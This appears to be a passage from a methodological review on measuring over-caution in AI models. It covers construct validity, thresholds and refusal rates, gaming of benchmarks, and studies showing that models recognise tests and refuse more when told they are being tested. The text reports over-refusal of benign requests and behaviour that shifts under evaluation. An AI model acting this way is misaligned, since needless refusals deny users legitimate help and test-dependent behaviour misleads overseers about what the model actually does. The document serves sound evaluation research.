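A score has construct validity if it is good evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

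*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that researchers need to check a test's validity because nobody can measure an abstract capability directly, the way they can measure a person's height. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of what it is meant to measure. A test of over-caution that uses only dangerous-sounding questions lacks content validity, because models also refuse requests that sound ordinary. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that a test doesn't also track something unrelated.

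*SSP-Bench* (2026) shows how a combined score can fail the convergence check. It compared models' rankings on newly generated safety tests with their rankings on an existing leaderboard. The leaderboard's overall safety score mixed several different things, and its rank correlation with the new tests was −0.02. The correlation was 0.67 for the part of the score that measures refusal of adversarial requests.

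Thresholds have the same problem if testers treat them as measures of general caution. FLIPACT's criterion hardly predicted the criterion on other tests, and for some models it mostly reflected a preference for the word No. These results count against its convergent and discriminant validity. The claim that TFv6 enters half of the 2.82 m gaps between parked cars is narrower and needs much less support, because it describes the measured behaviour almost directly.

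### The measures side by side

| | One-sided rate | Two-sided summary | Threshold and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Good with enough items | Good with enough items of both kinds | Good for steep curves, poor for flat ones |
| Independence from the test mix | None | Partial, since difficulty still matters | Good along the swept axis |
| Prediction of behaviour elsewhere | Good from real traffic, poor from selected hard cases | Mixed | Weak so far |
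| Guidance on what to fix | Little | Which mistake is more common | Direction, size and location of the error |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor | Better | Better, but a policy can learn the axis |
| Cost | Low | Moderate | High |

Thresholds can be as repeatable as rates. In the earlier five-width example, 50 runs gave a threshold of 2.6 m, with a standard error of 4.8 cm, and an overall entry rate of 50%, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. The five widths, 20 cm apart, represent a 1 m range, so the rate's error corresponds to 4.7 cm. The two measures are about equally precise because the curve rises from nearly zero to nearly one within that range. On FLIPACT, both slope and criterion had a split-half reliability above 0.9, meaning separate halves of the questions gave similar results.

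Two-sided data are often enough to decide what to fix. Dong and colleagues tested five models on five tests, steering them towards acting, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. When they used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the steering, only one combination got worse. A threshold is most useful when the developer needs to know how far to move the switching point, or when the errors occur only in one part of the range.

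A developer can reduce the over-refusal rate to zero by making a model answer everything. Two-sided summaries remove that shortcut, but developers can still train a model on examples similar to the test items. A sweep may be especially easy to learn because its items follow a pattern, and the gain may not carry over to other tests, as with the models trained on FLIPACT's answers. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) argues that any influential benchmark becomes a target and recommends generating new scenarios automatically, but it doesn't test how well this works.

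Thresholds and rates take different amounts of work to measure, mainly because each threshold applies to one situation. Estimating a rate near 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 independent requests, and estimating two such rates takes 200. If a sweep to find one threshold takes 50 runs, covering ten scenes takes 500. Designing a valid axis for the sweep may also be harder than running the tests.

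### Can a model tell that it is in a sweep?

Language models often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests, including *XSTest*, and from real use. The models' AUC for telling the two kinds apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly referred to the format, such as exam-style questions.

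Some of this ability is probably just recognizing the format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, and the best reached an AUC of 0.71. On prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best AUC was 0.62, and several good detectors scored close to chance or below it.

Telling a model it is being tested can make it more cautious. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four open models that a conversation was a scored safety test. Across English and five Indian languages, refusals rose by 13.8 percentage points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for benign ones. In English, refusals of benign requests rose by only 1.1 points.

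A small rise in refusals of benign requests can mean a larger rise near the threshold. In the Indian languages, refusals of benign requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. If the benign requests lie close together on a logistic curve and the cue shifts the whole curve equally, the model would now refuse 63% of the time when given a request it previously refused half the time. A sweep that models recognise as a test could therefore overstate their caution.

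When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18% to 13%. It fell to 12% when they said that the situation was real, so the effect isn't specific to tests. Both cues may make a request seem more serious. Because the researchers told the models what was happening, these experiments don't show what a model does when it works this out for itself.

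No study appears to have tested whether models recognise a graded series as a test more easily than separate prompts. A model can notice the series only if it sees more than one item. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) ran each of its 480 trials in a separate session to avoid carry-over. But a single prompt can still look artificial, and the riskier versions may look more like tests than the harmless ones. If they do, recognition would change the shape of the response curve as well as its position.

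*Propensity Inference* (2026) includes a check that would suit a sweep. The researchers changed test scenarios one feature at a time and examined whether each change made models more likely to mention being tested. They could do this only for models whose reasoning they could read consistently, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition can also be measured inside the network, but *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that the choice of prompts used to build the measure can change how models rank, and recommends using many prompts.

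### What a useful report would contain

A report on over-caution should let readers see how often a policy is too cautious, where this happens and what it costs. It would include:

- **The claim and the reference.** The tester states which cases warrant action and why, and recalculates the results under other reasonable references.
- **Both error rates.** Needless refusals and wrong actions appear separately, with intervals, and the tester describes how they chose the cases. Partial answers have their own category.
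- **The response curve, if there is a meaningful axis.** The tester gives the raw counts, the threshold offset and the slope, or states that the policy has no threshold in the tested range.
- **The limits of the result.** The report lists the inputs that stayed fixed and shows whether the result holds for other wordings, scenes or tasks.
- **A check for test recognition.** For language models, the tester compares how test-like the prompts look at each level and repeats some of them in a more natural form.
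- **The cost in use.** A rate over representative traffic shows how many needless refusals users would meet, and an estimate of the time or money lost to each one turns that rate into a cost.
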